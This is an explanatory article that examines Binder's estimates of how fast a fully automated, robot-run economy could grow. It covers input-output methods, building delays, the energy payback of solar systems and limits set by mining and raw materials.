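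The United States scores 0.54 in this comparison, 11% below the 0.61 that Binder gets from the detailed American tables. He attributes the gap to the comparison's broader industry categories and concludes that the typical OECD country is probably closer to 0.6. But the OECD calculation also uses different capital data and a cruder estimate of what the capital consists of, so the categories may not explain the whole gap.

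### Fixed recipes

Binder assumes that robots take over the work and nothing else changes, so mines still buy lunches for their staff and trucks still have cabs. Producers would actually drop these costs and switch to methods that suit cheap labour and expensive capital, as von Neumann's model allows. History suggests that the effect could be large. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the maximum growth rate calculated from American tables has more than halved over the past seven decades, because manufacturers kept replacing workers with machines and so needed more capital for each unit of output. Keeping production methods fixed as they were in 2017 therefore probably makes the growth estimate too low.

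Assuming constant returns could make the estimate too low or too high. Factories often become more efficient as they produce more, which the model leaves out. But existing plants already occupy many of the best sites, with good ports, plentiful water and cheap power nearby, so the next plant may need more inputs per unit of output than the average existing one.

Imports are a related problem because Binder treats the United States as a closed economy. In his model, American factories use American recipes to make everything the country now imports. For a product that the country mostly imports, the recipe may describe only the few specialised firms that still make it at home.

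### Dollars and averages

The tables are in dollars, while the growth calculation uses physical quantities. This causes no error as long as each industry makes one product and charges every buyer the same price. Suppose that in the two-industry economy a unit of machines costs $10 and a unit of electricity $1. A dollar's worth of machines then takes 2 cents of electricity, and the capacity to generate a dollar's worth of electricity a year takes $40 of machines. The product is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, the same as 0.2 × 4 in physical units, so the growth rate is still 1/1.8.

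Problems arise when one category covers different products. A dollar spent on "machinery" can buy part of a tractor or part of a precision grinder, which need different materials and factories. Hamburger and colleagues would have preferred physical quantities from engineering data. But they doubted that anyone would ever collect them for the thousands of goods in an economy, and expected dollars at existing prices to remain the best substitute.

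Averaging different factories together can make the estimated growth rate too high or too low. Suppose half of the machine output in the example comes from factories that need 1 unit of capital per unit of output, and half from factories that need 3. A table that merges them shows an average of 2, which gives a growth rate of 1/2.8 = 0.36 per year. The true rate is 0.56 if growth requires only the products of the factories that need 1 unit, and 0.26 if it requires only the products of those that need 3. Binder's capital data are especially prone to this error because 398 industries share about 70 figures.

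Binder believes that averaging lowers his estimates, and the comparison with the OECD tables somewhat supports this. But an average can also hide a small industry that is unusually slow to expand. Binder conceded to a reader that he might be missing a bottleneck in chip production hidden within a larger category.

The capital figures also cover only equipment and structures, not land or inventories (the stocks of materials and unfinished goods that a growing industry has to build up). Allowing for delays partly corrects for this.

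### Wear and obsolescence

BEA estimates depreciation from the ages at which firms retire their assets. In Binder's main results, a machine therefore loses the same share of its value each year whether it runs for 40 hours a week or 168. That is reasonable for a pipeline, which mostly corrodes, but not for a cutting machine, which wears out faster the more it runs.

If all wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week. With free labour, it would fall from 0.85 to about 0.83 and from 1.38 to 1.29, respectively. An error in the other direction partly offsets this, because firms retire many machines when better ones come out, which would not happen in a model where technology stands still. The choice of depreciation method therefore matters much less than the cost of computing or the averages within industries.

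### Replications and replies

Binder's series is only a few months old, and as of October 2026 it appears that nobody has published an independent replication of his calculation and no economist has responded to it in detail. An outside check would be most useful for the appendices, because they contain the derivation and most of the decisions about data. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says that he wrote them with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text.

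Economists have long used this method on real data. Under a contract with the US Office of Naval Research, Hamburger and colleagues applied von Neumann's model to American input-output tables for 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947, which they condensed to nine industries. They argued that the model could be used for planning as well as theory, but they did not examine what would happen if machines did all the work.

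Jones and Tonetti come closest to an opposing argument, with a model in which slow tasks hold back total output. Binder's model is even stricter in one respect, because no input can replace another and a shortage of any one stops production. It still produces fast growth because every input, including labour, comes from industries that can expand.

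## Building time and other delays

A lag is the delay between committing materials to a project and getting output from it. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the rest of the economy grows, the more output is lost to the delay. An economy that would double every 10 months without delays doubles every 14 months if all new capital takes six months to start producing, and every 22 months if it takes two years.

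### The lag equation

According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year lag adds only about 10% to the effective cost of capital at today's interest rates of around 5% a year. But an economy growing at 0.8 per year becomes almost five times as large in two years, so a plant that opens then is only about a fifth as large, relative to the economy, as it would have been at the start.

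To calculate the effect on growth, let K be the capital stock and a the rate at which it would grow if new capital started work at once. With all output reinvested, the economy makes a × K of new capital a year. If there is a lag of L years, the capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

In steady growth at rate g, the stock L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gL). Putting this into the equation and dividing by today's stock gives

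g = a × e^(−gL).

Since g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by guessing and correcting. For a = 0.8 and L = 0.5, a guess of 0.8 on the right gives 0.54 on the left. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, then 0.59, and the guesses settle at 0.594.

| Growth without delay (a) | Lag (L) | Growth with delay (g) | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
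| 0.8 | 6 months | 0.59 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 2 years | 0.38 | 10 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.13 | 4 months | 7 months |

The same six-month lag takes away 26% of the growth rate in the first row and 43% in the third.

*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey, traces the model of delay behind this equation to the economist Michał Kalecki in 1935 and interprets the solution as the highest growth rate the economy can attain. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proved that there is only one such steady rate and that the economy approaches it in waves. A burst of building produces a burst of output one lag later, so growth measured over a single year could be well above or below the steady rate.

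The equation treats a as growth net of wear, which slightly overstates g because owners also have to start building replacements in advance. If 10% of capital wears out each year, g in the first row falls from 0.594 to about 0.575.

### When the lag sets the pace

Better technology raises a, but the gain shrinks as growth speeds up.

| Growth without delay (a) | Growth with a 6-month lag | Growth with a 3-month lag |
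|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 3.41 |
| 20 | 3.49 | 5.31 |

With a six-month lag, raising *a* tenfold, from 2 to 20, only triples the growth rate. Halving the lag raises the growth rate by 14% in the top row and 52% in the bottom row. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) describes the same pattern for single technologies, where construction speed limits growth if building takes much longer than earning back the investment.

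A small percentage improvement in productivity and the same percentage cut in the lag help equally when gL = 1, meaning that the economy grows 2.7-fold during one lag. Below that point, productivity matters more. In the first case above, gL is only 0.3, and productivity matters more than three times as much. So delays slow growth significantly with today's production methods, but they would be the main limit on growth only with much faster technologies.

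The cases above assume that every project takes equally long. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) instead lets the delay vary, so that some capital starts work almost immediately and some much later. If the average delay is 1/a, growth falls to 62% of a, compared with 57% for a fixed delay of the same length (the third case above). Growth is faster when the delay varies because capital that arrives early has more time to multiply.

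By the paper's own estimates, the effect of delays is probably too large to ignore beside its other uncertainties, although the paper does so. It puts typical delays at a few years. Its growth rate without delay, a, is about 0.67 per year if the economy reinvests everything. With an average delay of three years, its formula gives 0.33, half that rate and barely above the 0.3 that it counts as explosive growth.

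### Why the lag is shorter than the building time

Binder sets the lag between spending on a factory and using it at half the building time, which is the average if spending is even. If a factory takes a year to build, the builder lays the foundations about a year before they are useful but installs the last cables only a few days before, so the average lag is six months.

The exact figure is slightly higher in a growing economy, because tying up materials earlier forfeits more growth. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, a one-year project has an effective lag of 6.3 months, and a two-year project has one of 13 months.

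The rule fails when spending is uneven. Suppose half the cost of a one-year project is machinery that arrives after three months. The machinery sits unused for nine months and everything else for six on average, so the average lag is 7.5 months. If the machinery arrived near the end instead, the lag would be shorter than six months.

Commissioning, the period of testing and adjustment before a plant works properly, adds more to the lag per month than construction does, because the whole investment is already in place. A plant that takes 12 months to build and six to commission has an average lag of 12 months (six from construction and six from commissioning). Halving the total time would underestimate the lag at nine months.

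Building in phases shortens the lag because the first part of a site can start work while builders finish the rest. Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Consequences of Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects* that differences in how projects spread their investment over time help explain why some countries grow faster and more steadily than others.

### How long plants take to build

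Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is usually cited as the record for fast construction. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* says Tesla built it in 168 days, while Denain and Rivière put the time from groundbreaking to trial production at eight months. The figures would agree if the 168 days were working days, at five a week. A factory in trial production is also still some way from full output.

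| Project | Time to build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China, at best | 6–9 months | Denain and Rivière |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 months | Denain and Rivière |
| New factory in most Western countries | over 2 years | Denain and Rivière |
| American car plant converted to a new product | 6–10 months | Denain and Rivière |

Long building times in the West are not new. *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) collected reports on new plants from newspapers and trade journals and found that they took around two years to build on average in most industries. Large projects generally took no longer than small ones.

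xAI finished its Colossus data centre in a record 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, but one to two years is more typical. Epoch AI expects one to three years for sites that need more than a gigawatt of power, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion.

Among large Indian projects, the median building time is 2.5 years, but a tenth take ten years or more. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, an economy grows 400-fold in ten years, so money put into that slowest tenth would be almost a total loss. Firms would have a strong reason to avoid such projects or speed them up. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) treats building time as partly dependent on firms' own behaviour and uses Indian project data to measure how firms respond.

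Customers often wait much longer for heavy equipment than it takes to make. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, an airliner 9 to 12 months and a ship's hull a year, though customers wait years for all three. Gas turbines also have backlogs of several years. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, but chip plants need a long commissioning period first, as do power stations, refineries and metal works. Mines also have delays, which belong under raw materials.

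### What these times do to growth

Binder's input-output model uses separate lags for structures and equipment. Structures make up about half of the capital by value. The growth rates in the table assume emergency utilisation and include robots and computing, but do not yet account for more expensive mining and fuel. Without any lag, the growth rate is 0.79.

| Equipment lag | Structures: 3 months | Structures: 6 months | Structures: 1 year | Structures: 2 years |
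|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

By the half-time rule, a factory built in six months has a lag of three months, and one built in two years has a lag of a year. In the top row, replacing the best Chinese building time with a typical Western one therefore lengthens the doubling time only from about 12 months to 14. The slowest combination in the table gives a doubling time of a year and a half.

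Binder's main estimate assumes a six-month lag for structures, which corresponds to a building time of one year. Chinese builders often work that fast already, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months, so the estimate does not depend on record speeds. Its assumption of a one-month lag for equipment is more optimistic.

### Permits, physical work and commissioning

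Automation would shorten some of these delays much more than others. American commercial projects that reach construction typically spend about a year and a half in planning first, roughly as long as the building work itself. AI could speed up the design work in that period, but some of the time is spent waiting for permission, and faster machines would not shorten steps such as public consultation.

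Waiting for permits before construction also differs from waiting during it, because the builder has not yet committed much steel or machinery. A firm that expects to need another plant in two years can apply now and use its materials elsewhere in the meantime. Waiting for a permit late in a project wastes much more, because the materials are already committed and even a finished plant can't run without an operating licence.

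Binder's more detailed calculation, in the third part of his series, removes all regulatory and administrative time. It shortens physical work to the fastest times builders have already achieved and cuts commissioning time to about a third. Some steps take a minimum time no matter how many workers are added. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and chip plants need time to raise the share of working chips. Binder still allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure, for example.

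With separate delays for each industry, growth is 0.68 per year, close to the 0.66 in the table above, so the physical limits are fairly unimportant at this speed. Removing all regulatory delay is a larger assumption, because it depends on what governments will allow. If approvals kept finished structures idle for an extra year or so, growth would move towards the right-hand column of the table.

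### The dispute over order backlogs

Binder leaves order backlogs out of his lags. If a transformer takes three months to make but arrives three years after it was ordered, he counts only the three months, because the manufacturer uses no copper or steel for it while the order is waiting.

A critic can answer that a sudden boom produces this kind of queue. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 transformers a year, and orders jump to 300 a year. If it takes a year to expand the plant to match, 200 orders will be unfilled by then. New customers then wait an extra eight months, even though each transformer still takes three months to make. This extra wait lasts as long as orders and output stay equal.

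Newmark's *Backlog Blues* (2022), a property broker's report, found that construction starts on American warehouses and factories rose 64% between 2019 and 2021 while completions rose only 5.7%, and that projects were taking five months longer. This is weaker evidence that high demand slows construction than it seems, because many buildings started in 2021 would not have been finished that year anyway, and the pandemic had disrupted supplies as well as raising demand. Koeva Brooks found that ordinary booms and recessions made no difference to building times, but a rush to automate the whole economy would be far larger than an ordinary boom and could still cause delays.

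Binder is right about steady growth. Transformer manufacturers then expand at the same rate as their customers, who know roughly what they will need and can order early. An old backlog also adds less delay as output grows. If the manufacturer in the example doubled its output to 600 a year while 200 orders remained outstanding, the extra wait would fall from eight months to four. A queue would slow steady growth only if it left other capital idle, such as a finished power station with no transformer.

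Building time and other delays would slow growth at the start. Denain and Rivière expect that when demand for robots surges, companies will spend much of the first year building factories rather than robots. Binder also expects machine tools to be in short supply and investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the start-up years and limits each industry's output to what its existing plant can make, so a shortage of transformer factories already slows growth in the model. Adding the full order backlog to the lag would count much of that shortage twice.

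## Energy payback as a speed limit

Power stations take energy to build, so a power supply can grow only as fast as it can provide the energy to build more of itself. With today's solar panels, this limits a fully automated economy to less than half the growth rate it could reach by burning fossil fuels. Much lighter panels could in theory generate enough energy in about two weeks to build an equal set of panels, wires and storage, but nobody has built such a system.

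### Where the limit comes from

A power system's embodied energy is all the energy used to make it, from raw material to finished product, and its energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver that much energy. NREL (2024), the US government's renewable energy laboratory, also counts the energy used to run and dispose of the system. Disposal hardly matters in a fast-growing economy, because it comes decades later, when energy is far more plentiful.

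Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so it repays that energy in 10 days. A field of 1,000 such panels yields 10,000 MJ a day, enough to make 100 more. The next day there are 1,100 panels, which yield enough to make 110 more. The field grows at 0.1 per day and doubles in 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 days. This is less than the payback time because the new panels also supply energy for making more.

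More generally, let a power system deliver P units of energy a year and have a payback time of T years. Its embodied energy is then P × T. To grow at rate g, it has to spend g × P × T a year on new equipment, and it has only P to spend. Therefore

g ≤ 1/T, and the doubling time is at least 0.693 × T.

This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that all the energy goes into new panels and that nothing else limits their production. If half the energy went to other uses, the field in the example would take 13.9 days to double.

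### The energy in materials and machines

Binder used the figures below in June 2026, when he extended his series to energy production. The last column gives the thermodynamic minimum, the least energy any process could use to make the material from raw materials found in nature.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.8 | – |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
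| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

Cement accounts for most of the energy in concrete. If cement is about a seventh of the weight, making it takes roughly 5 MJ/kg. Handbooks often give much higher figures for aluminium because they include the fuel burnt to generate the smelter's electricity, not just the electricity. The silicon figure looks low for finished chips, since purifying silicon and growing it into crystals takes a lot of energy.

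A robot's materials give a rough lower estimate of its embodied energy. At the rates above, a humanoid containing 25 kg of steel, 25 kg of aluminium, 5 kg of copper and 5 kg of plastic would embody 325 + 1,900 + 185 + 140 = 2,550 MJ, or about 700 kilowatt-hours. This leaves out the battery, the magnets, the chips, the metal scrapped in machining and the energy the factories use, so the true figure could be several times higher. Even so, a robot that draws one kilowatt day and night would use about 700 kilowatt-hours every month, so running robots would probably take more energy than making them.

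Better chemistry can't reduce these figures by much. Turning iron ore into iron requires separating oxygen from the metal, and the strength of their bond sets a minimum energy that no invention can lower. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer usually takes extra heat-recovery equipment, which also has to be built.

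Copper is different because its common ores contain sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than separating the copper absorbs. Most of the energy used to produce copper goes into digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. But for most materials, the way to cut embodied energy substantially is to use less of them.

### Today's solar panels

Binder applied the payback idea to every industry in the input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long it must run to make enough of its own product to build a copy of itself, including the product its suppliers use. The calculation assumes full automation, emergency utilisation and no equipment that serves only human workers, and it leaves out building delays.

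| | Today's energy mix | All-electric, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback: electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback: oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback: machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback: iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback: computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy (per year) | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

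Solar power slows growth because nearly all of its cost comes at the start. A gas power station is fairly cheap to build but needs fuel for decades, while a solar farm needs no fuel but uses a lot of glass, silicon, aluminium and steel before it generates any power. Like building delays, committing materials early slows growth only slightly at today's rates, but much more in an economy that doubles every year or so.

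In the solar economy, electricity alone would limit growth to 1/1.6, or about 0.64 per year, even if everything else were free. Including the rest of industry lowers the rate to 0.48. A six-month lag on new capital would reduce it to about 0.39, for a doubling time of 1.8 years. This agrees with Binder's later remark that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would have a doubling time closer to two years than one.

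His headline figure of about one year therefore applies to an economy that still burns fossil fuels. It could burn them for a while, but cheap oil would run short after a few doublings, and carbon dioxide would limit the use of coal and gas. If growth is expected to continue past that point, or governments are expected to enforce climate targets, a doubling time of nearly two years is a better starting estimate for present technology.

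### Why published payback times differ

Most published payback times for solar power are shorter than 1.6 years. NREL's *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) gives a benchmark of 0.6 years for large American solar plants, and a range of 0.5 to 1.2. But such figures usually don't measure the payback that matters for growth.

Energy payback times measure how soon a solar plant saves as much fuel as its construction used. A fuel-burning power station turns about 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so each unit of solar electricity saves about 2.5 units of fuel. If a country generates 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity, for example, statisticians record it as 250 terawatt-hours of "primary energy" (Our World in Data, 2026).

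If building the country's solar plants had used 250 terawatt-hours of fuel, the payback time would be one year by this convention. An economy that runs entirely on solar power has no fuel to save, so if its factories needed the same 250 terawatt-hours as electricity, the payback time would be 2.5 years. The gap is often smaller because part of the fuel went into generating electricity and some electric processes need less energy than the fuel-burning ones they replace.

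The convention also affects comparisons between places. NREL finds a payback time of 0.5 years in Phoenix, 0.6 in Kansas and 1.2 in Seattle. Seattle's is longer partly because the city gets less sun and partly because its grid is more efficient, so a unit of solar electricity there saves less fuel. Only the difference in sunlight would matter in an economy that had stopped burning fuel.

Measuring output as electricity brings published figures closer to Binder's. Beck's preprint *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) estimates that a large solar plant in Central Europe takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours to build per kilowatt of peak capacity, and that each kilowatt generates 1.10 to 1.20 megawatt-hours a year. That implies a payback time of 1.7 to 2 years. Studies that follow the supply chain further back find about 3.5 to 4 megawatt-hours per kilowatt, which would mean three years or more.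 A desert site with twice the sunlight would halve these times.

Peer-reviewed estimates of energy payback time for large solar plants range from 1.2 to 5.3 years, depending on the technology and on which inputs researchers count. Many probably rest on outdated factory data. In 2026, the International Energy Agency's solar programme published its largest update of public manufacturing data in more than ten years, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Updates PV Life Cycle Data for Sustainability*. Binder's 1.6 years is near the short end of the peer-reviewed range, which is reasonable for new panels in a sunny place.

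His figure may still be too low for a working power system, because he describes a supply built from solar panels and doesn't mention batteries. Factories that run around the clock need power at night. Beck estimates how storage changes the energy return, which is the energy a system delivers over its life divided by the energy needed to build and maintain it. For a Central European mix of four-fifths wind and one-fifth solar, the return is 10.7 to 16 without storage and 7.1 to 12.5 with one hour of batteries. With 24 hours of batteries it falls to between 0.7 and 2.3, and a system with a return below 1 never delivers as much energy as it uses.

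These returns don't translate directly into growth limits. They include replacement batteries needed only many years later, which would barely slow a fast-growing economy, and they are based on sunlight in Central Europe, though the industry could move to a desert. They still suggest that an economy relying on today's batteries every night would grow more slowly than 0.48 per year. Running factories only in daylight would avoid the need for batteries but leave most of the equipment idle more than half the time.

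### How fossil power can pay back in a month

The 30-day payback for today's electric power looks inconsistent with Binder's other figures. He cites studies that put the payback times of present-day energy sources, including fossil fuels, at around one year, and says they broadly match his tables. His solar figure does match, but his fossil figure is about one-twelfth as long.

The likely reason is that his 30-day figure includes only electricity. Steelworks, cement kilns and trucks mostly burn fuel, which the tables record as the output of other industries. Suppose a power station takes 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 1,000 gigawatt-hours of fuel to build, and generates 1,200 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. It generates the electricity used to build it in one month, but takes 11 months to match the electricity and fuel combined. Studies of payback times include both.

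In the all-electric economy, furnaces and trucks also run on electricity, so the power sector must supply nearly all the energy. The increase from 30 days to 1.6 years reflects both the extra material in solar panels and this change in what the payback time counts. The two growth rates for the whole economy, 1.15 and 0.48, are a fairer comparison because each includes every form of energy.

### A solar system designed to last one year

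Today's panels have thick glass and metal frames because their owners want them to last 25 years or more. That durability matters little in an economy that doubles every few months, since most of its panels are new. Binder therefore asked how little material a solar power system would need if it had to work for only one year.

His panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which machines would unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, and most of the panel's weight is the plastic that protects them.

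A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it would receive an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night, convert 25% of that to electricity, and lose a fifth of that electricity to dust, heat and wiring. That leaves 40 watts, or 3.5 MJ a day, so the film alone would generate the energy used to make it in about 1.2 days.

The rest of the system takes much more energy to make than the film. Binder assumes that factories are 1,000 km from the panels and that batteries power them at night.

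| Part of the system | Embodied energy per watt delivered (MJ) | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into the transmission line's aluminium conductors and steel towers. If factories stood next to the panels, the whole system would take 4.3 days to generate the energy used to build it. With a 3,000 km line, it would take 28 days.

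The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust in air. This wastes almost half of the electricity, but the ore takes almost no energy to produce, so building the batteries takes very little energy relative to what they store. With a 1,000 km transmission line, storage even shortens the payback time. Without storage, the line has to carry the midday peak and then stands idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor and the payback time rises to 12.3 days.

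If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy, the 1,000 km system with storage would pay back its energy in 3.4 days instead of 10. Most of the reduction from today's payback time of a year or more to 10 days comes from using less material.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days include the energy used to make the power system, but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories that make it. As with the factory costs in a robot's price, this omission matters more the faster the economy grows, because if the economy doubles in weeks, most smelters are only weeks old.

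An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and in a year it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium, which embody 62 million MJ. The cell must therefore run for about 15.5 days to produce aluminium that embodies as much energy as the cell does. If the economy grows at rate g per day, it has to expand its smelters by a fraction g each day, which adds 15.5 × g to each unit of energy that goes into aluminium. Aluminium accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days, so its smelters add 2.97 × 15.5 × g, or about 46g days.

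Binder did this for 36 processes, and together the factories add 154g days. The full payback time is 10.4 + 154g, and growth is one divided by that, which gives

10.4g + 154g² = 1.

The solution is g = 0.0536 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. At that growth rate, the factories add 8.3 days to the payback time, nearly as much as the power system. They would add less than five hours at a growth rate of 0.48 per year.

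Delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Panels generate nothing until sunrise, and most factories would take two to three weeks to build. The hottest furnaces would take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they warm up too fast.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
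| Factories beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The top two rows have very different payback times but almost the same doubling time, because factories become the main limit. Storage also reduces the number of factories needed, since they would otherwise stop every night. Binder estimates that even if materials spent 12 days in transit or waiting at every step of the supply chain, doubling times would stay at about a month or less.

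### How far to trust the design

Nobody has built this system or any large part of it. Binder designed it with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, and used a later version to estimate the size and building time of the factories. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust.

The perovskite film is the obvious weak point. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency, but manufacturers do not yet make them on a large scale, and the design needs them to survive a year outdoors behind very thin protection. Early failure would slow growth only modestly. If the power system lasts L days, the 1 in the equation above becomes 1 − e^(−gL), because some output has to replace failed equipment. If everything, including transmission lines, failed after 60 days, the doubling time without delays would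 rise from 13 days to 13.3. If everything lasted only 30 days, it would be about 16 days. Film at half the expected efficiency would raise the payback time from 10.4 to about 12 days.

The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, while a year has 8,760. But the catalyst makes up less than 3% of a battery's embodied energy, and switching to existing alternatives would lower the share of electricity that the battery returns only from 55% to 50%. It would matter more if the iron batteries failed altogether, because sealed batteries such as lithium-ion need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. If they also took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time would rise to about four weeks. The silicon figure is also doubtful, but a tenfold increase in it would add only about a day.

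An error shared by all the factory estimates would be harder to notice. Binder checked for this by replacing his light, specially designed factories with the much heavier ones in the input-output tables, which raised the doubling time from 13 days to 32. This is reassuring about the factories, but both calculations use the same list of parts for the power system, so the check can't reveal anything missing from that list. The design makes a payback time of weeks plausible for lightweight solar power, though a working field of film panels would be much better evidence.

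This does not mean an economy could double in two weeks, because the rest of industry also has to copy itself. In Binder's tables, making energy free raises the growth rate with today's energy mix only from 1.15 to 1.5 per year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then become the main limits. Binder expects mining and smelting could keep up with much faster growth, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

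## Raw materials and mining

Raw materials are a common reason to doubt that industry could double every year. Metal ores could support about three doublings even if producers kept using as much copper per unit of output as they do now. Ore would get more expensive to extract as miners used up the best deposits, but this would barely slow growth. Oil would run short sooner than metal ores, and the time needed to open new mines could hold growth back for several years at the start.

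### How much metal is left

Reserves are the ore that companies could profitably mine today. Resources also include poorer deposits and, in the widest estimates, undiscovered ones. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year and has reserves of 980 million tonnes, which would last 43 years at today's rate but just under five years if output doubled every year. With the same annual doubling, even the 5 to 6 billion tonnes in the widest estimates of resources would last only about seven years.

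If copper use grows in step with the economy, copper would run out when the economy reaches about eight times today's size, or after three doublings. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy twice today's size would need another 800 million tonnes, which is less than current reserves. One five times today's size would need another 3,200 million, which is more than the 2,100 million that geologists have identified but less than they expect to exist. At ten times today's size, the extra 7,200 million tonnes would exceed even the broadest estimates.

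Producers would probably switch to aluminium before then. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable for most industrial uses but less so inside a robot's joints.

Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and producers could extract it from ordinary clay if good ore ran short. Iron is also abundant, with more than 800 billion tonnes of ore resources compared with 2.5 billion tonnes mined a year. Iron's abundance matters more than copper's scarcity because a fast-growing industrial base would be made mostly of steel and concrete.

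### Why poorer ore costs more

An ore's grade is the share of its weight that is metal. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Miners blast the ore, haul it to a mill and grind it to powder, then separate the copper minerals into a concentrate of about 30% copper. Halving the grade means moving and grinding twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes roughly twice the energy and twice as many trucks and mills. The smelter's costs stay the same because it still receives a 30% concentrate.

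The table shows Binder's estimates for copper as the economy grows. The ore weight follows from the grade and excludes waste rock and processing losses.

| Size of the economy | Copper in the ore | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times today's | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
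| 10 times today's | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

These grades are for the last and poorest ore that each economy needs, so the average cost of all the ore mined would be lower. Studies differ on how much grade affects cost. Binder cites a comparison of 34 metals by Fizaine and Court (2015), which implies that halving the grade raises energy use across the whole supply chain by only about 50%. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found that halving the grade more than doubles the costs of mining and milling alone, because poorer ore also needs finer grinding. Binder's rule lies between these two estimates.

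The rule fails at very low grades. In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper occur in two forms. Some sits in distinct mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. The rest is spread through common rock as single atoms, and extracting it means breaking down the rock chemically. For copper, the boundary is thought to lie near a grade of 0.1%, below which extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Ordinary milling becomes impractical at about 0.2%, so the bottom row of the table is already doubtful.

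Iron and aluminium have no such barrier. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, and Binder estimates that iron mines in an economy ten times today's size would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today. Nickel mines would need four times as much. Nodules on the floor of the Pacific contain twice as much nickel as all reserves on land, and vehicles could collect them without any drilling, but as of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially.

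Dysprosium, which keeps the strong magnets in motors working at high temperatures, is harder to supply. It occurs mixed with other rare earths that are much more common. Miners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium, so if the economy grew tenfold, the capital needed per tonne of dysprosium might rise sevenfold. Motors can use other magnets, but the cheap alternative, ferrite, stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

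### What this does to growth

Binder tested these costs by raising the capital that each kind of mine needs and recalculating the maximum growth rate. The rates include robots and computing at emergency utilisation but exclude building delays. With today's mines, the rate is 0.788 per year.

| Type of mining | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
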